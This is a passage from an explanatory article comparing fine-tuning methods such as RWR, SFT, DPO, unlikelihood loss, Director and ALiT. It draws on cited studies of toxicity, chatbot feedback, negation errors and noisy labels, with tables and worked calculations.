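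RWR was therefore close to plain SFT on the scored dataset. It may have done worse than the SFT model because this dataset was worse. If the scored responses included the losing answers from the comparisons, RWR trained the model to imitate them with nearly full weight.

The weights varied even less in the pretraining study. For toxicity, the reward was minus the estimated probability that a sentence was toxic, and β was 1. A sentence that was certain to be toxic had a weight of 0.37, so RWR could reduce a sentence's influence by at most 63%. For personal data, β was 10. A 50-character sentence containing one name would have a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998, almost the same as a clean sentence's weight.

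The loss of ability may be due to batch size. In the toxicity task, RWR and AWR did poorly on GLUE, but they also used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did. Since every model trained on the same number of tokens, theirs received one sixteenth as many updates. In the personal-data task, they used the same batch size as the others, and the deficit mostly disappeared.

Korbak and colleagues tuned these settings, choosing β by the samples' scores and their divergence from GPT-3. Smaller values either looked worse in their tests or were ones they didn't try. The results still don't show how RWR performs when the weights differ strongly. The unlikelihood loss had a similar problem on code, where the chosen weight for bad lines was only 0.01, which may be why it hardly improved the style.

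### Weak and strong starting models

The best method can also depend on the starting model. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues paid workers to talk to chatbots that could search the internet. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they explained what was wrong and supplied a better search query, a relevant passage from the search results or a better reply. In the first round of training data, about 52% of the 38,523 replies were satisfactory.

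The researchers used this feedback to train two chatbots with about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. New conversations with people then showed how many of the replies were good:

| Training | Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Reranking with a reward model | Good or bad | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| SFT on the reward model's favourite samples | Good or bad | 36.4% | not listed |
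| Director | Good or bad | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| SFT on better replies | Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| SFT on better searches and passages | Corrected steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Director with corrected steps | Both | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Director, which adds a classifier that judges every possible next word, was the best way to use the good and bad labels on both chatbots. For BlenderBot 2, the labels helped less than the corrected replies did, while for SeeKeR they helped more. Labels can only help a model choose among replies it might already produce, and SeeKeR had more good ones to choose from. A corrected reply gives a weaker model an answer it might not have produced.

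Reranking raised the share of good replies by only three or four points. If replies were good independently of each other and the reward model never made a mistake, choosing the best of four would have raised BlenderBot 2's share from 33% to 80%. But replies to the same prompt are not independent, because a bad search spoils all of them. The corrected searches addressed this cause, whereas the labels only marked replies as bad.

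Some of the methods that improved results in the table did not raise the workers' final ratings. Workers rated each conversation with BlenderBot 2 out of 5, and the average before training was 3.09. The average was 3.07 with Director, 3.00 with reranking and 2.83 after SFT on the replies that the reward model scored highest. Only the methods that used written feedback raised the average, with corrected replies raising it to 3.37.

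Xu and colleagues warn that unpaid users would behave differently. They might not bother to write corrections, and some would deliberately teach the chatbot falsehoods or abuse. A company that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is limited to the half of the table's methods that worked less well, at least for a weak model.

### What should the model say instead?

A recent experiment shows more directly why it matters whether the data contain a good response. Language models often answer questions as if the word "not" were missing. For example, they answer "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in Gemma 3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

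The data consisted of 14,951 pairs of questions, each with an ordinary question and a negated one. The model's own answer to the ordinary question served as the bad response to the negated one. The good response was an answer, such as a different city, taken at random from another question of the same type. SFT used only the good response, the unlikelihood loss used only the bad one, and DPO used both. Every method also penalized changes to the model's answers to the ordinary questions.

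The researchers checked whether the answer changed under negation and, if it did, whether it was still the right kind of answer. Multiplying the two gives the share of usable answers. Diversity is 100% minus the share taken by the most common answer to each type of question:

| Training | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Usable answers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58.0% | 90.9% |
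| Unlikelihood loss | 99.95% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 73.6% |
| SFT | 96.8% | 100% | 96.8% | 8.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The unlikelihood loss and DPO almost eliminated the bad response, but the model also gave fewer usable answers than before. This was expected of the unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of "Madrid" without training the model to answer with a city. The penalty didn't help because it applied only to the ordinary questions.

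DPO produced the fewest usable answers, even though it had a good response to learn from. This looks like the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found, but Yoon and colleagues do not report the probabilities that would confirm it. Yoon and colleagues also ran DPO directly on the original model, whereas developers often run SFT on the good responses first.

SFT had the opposite problem. It nearly always gave the right kind of answer, but for each type of question, about 92% of its responses were the same answer. The good responses were random, so none was much more common than the rest, and a slight preference for one could decide every answer. This fails when the preferred answer is the one to avoid. In such cases, SFT lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

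The last method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), is the researchers' own. Adding "not" to a question already shifts the model's logits in the right direction, but too weakly, so ALiT amplifies the shift. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 8 and "Paris" a logit of 6 for the ordinary question, and "not" changes them to 7 and 6.5. The model still answers "Madrid". ALiT multiplies both changes by the smallest number that puts "Paris" as far ahead as "Madrid" was before. Here that number is 2.67, and the model trains to match the resulting logits of 5.33 for "Madrid" and 7.33 for "Paris". The correction is larger when the model was more confident in the original answer, and it needs no good response from the data.

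All the trained models kept their general ability, averaging between 77.0% and 78.0% on four standard tests. Yoon and colleagues trained on short factual answers, where almost any other city would have been acceptable. Most prompts have far fewer acceptable alternatives, so a method that only lowers the probability of the bad response should do even worse on them.

### Does it matter who wrote the responses?

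The studies took their good and bad responses from different sources. The pretraining study used web text that no language model in the experiment had written. Squeezing tends to be worst for text that a model would hardly ever produce, and the unlikelihood loss was the least consistent method in that study. But in the negation study, training lowered the probability of the model's own answers and still damaged the model, so using on-policy responses is not enough to prevent damage.

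PPO was the only method in the NVIDIA comparison that learned from its own responses, and it had no clear advantage over reward conditioning, which trained on a fixed dataset. This result is more likely when the dataset already contains many good responses. When it contains few, the policy could generate better ones to learn from, provided the reward model scores them higher. Reinforcement learning also takes more effort to tune. Korbak and colleagues tried it during fine-tuning and left it out of their paper because they could not make it competitive.

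New samples helped more in conversation. Xu and colleagues redeployed their improved chatbots, collected another 70,351 labelled replies and trained SeeKeR with Director again. SeeKeR's replies then matched the reference replies slightly better on all three test sets, with F1 rising from 19.3 to 20.1 on the first. The second round had almost twice as much data as the first, so the gain may have come from having more feedback as well as newer feedback. The same uncertainty applies to the extra rounds of CRINGE training described earlier.

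### When some of the labels are wrong

All the methods depend on the labels, and no label source is perfect. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the three-response example are flipped at random. Of every 100 records, 27 copies of A, 6 of B and 1 of C now have a good label. The "good" set is therefore 79% A, 18% B and 3% C. The table shows what each method would do with these labels if the model fitted them perfectly. RWR counts a good label as 1 and a bad label as 0, and DPO uses comparisons of A with B or C, of which 10% come out the wrong way:

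| Method | A, sound | B, plausible but wrong | C, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all records | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Filtering | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Conditional training | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| RWR, β = 0.25 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| SFT on good labels, unlikelihood loss on bad labels | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 97% | 2% | under 1% |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 97% | 2% | under 1% |

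Filtering and conditional training imitate the "good" set, including its mistakes. As β falls, RWR approaches the same result but can never do better. The unlikelihood loss does better because it also uses the "bad" labels, which 54 of the 60 copies of B have. It has less effect on C, which is too rare for the loss to change its probability much.

Training with a reward model can move the policy further towards A because the reward model averages the labels. Since 90% of the copies of A are labelled good, compared with only 10% of the copies of B and C, the reward model gives A a score of 2.2 and the other two −2.2. This ranking is correct despite the labelling errors, so only the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards A. DPO averages its comparisons in a similar way. The developer can also correct the dataset by filtering on the reward model's scores instead of the original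 labels, which would leave only A.

Most responses in a real dataset occur only once, so labelling errors can't be averaged out over copies of the same response. The reward model has to generalize from similar responses that are labelled correctly, and a large model may memorize the mistake instead. Encouragingly, reward models in an experiment by Aouad and colleagues kept improving with more data even after noise had reversed a third of the labels.

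How much harm the errors do also depends on the share of good responses. If a fraction g of the records are good and a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the share of truly good responses in the "good" set is

(1 − e)g / [(1 − e)g + e(1 − g)].

If 10% of the labels are wrong, 99% of the responses labelled good really are good when 90% of the dataset is good, but only 22% are when 3% of the dataset is good. A developer therefore needs much more accurate labels to pick out a few good responses from a bad dataset than to remove a few bad responses from a good one.

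Averaging does not reduce errors that follow a pattern. If raters approve every copy of B because it reads well, the "good" set is one third A and two thirds B, and a reward model gives both the same score. An experiment can miss such errors if the same judge labels the training data and scores the results. In the pretraining study, the classifiers that labelled the training text also scored the finished models, so if a model had learned a classifier's mistakes, they would have been scored as correct.
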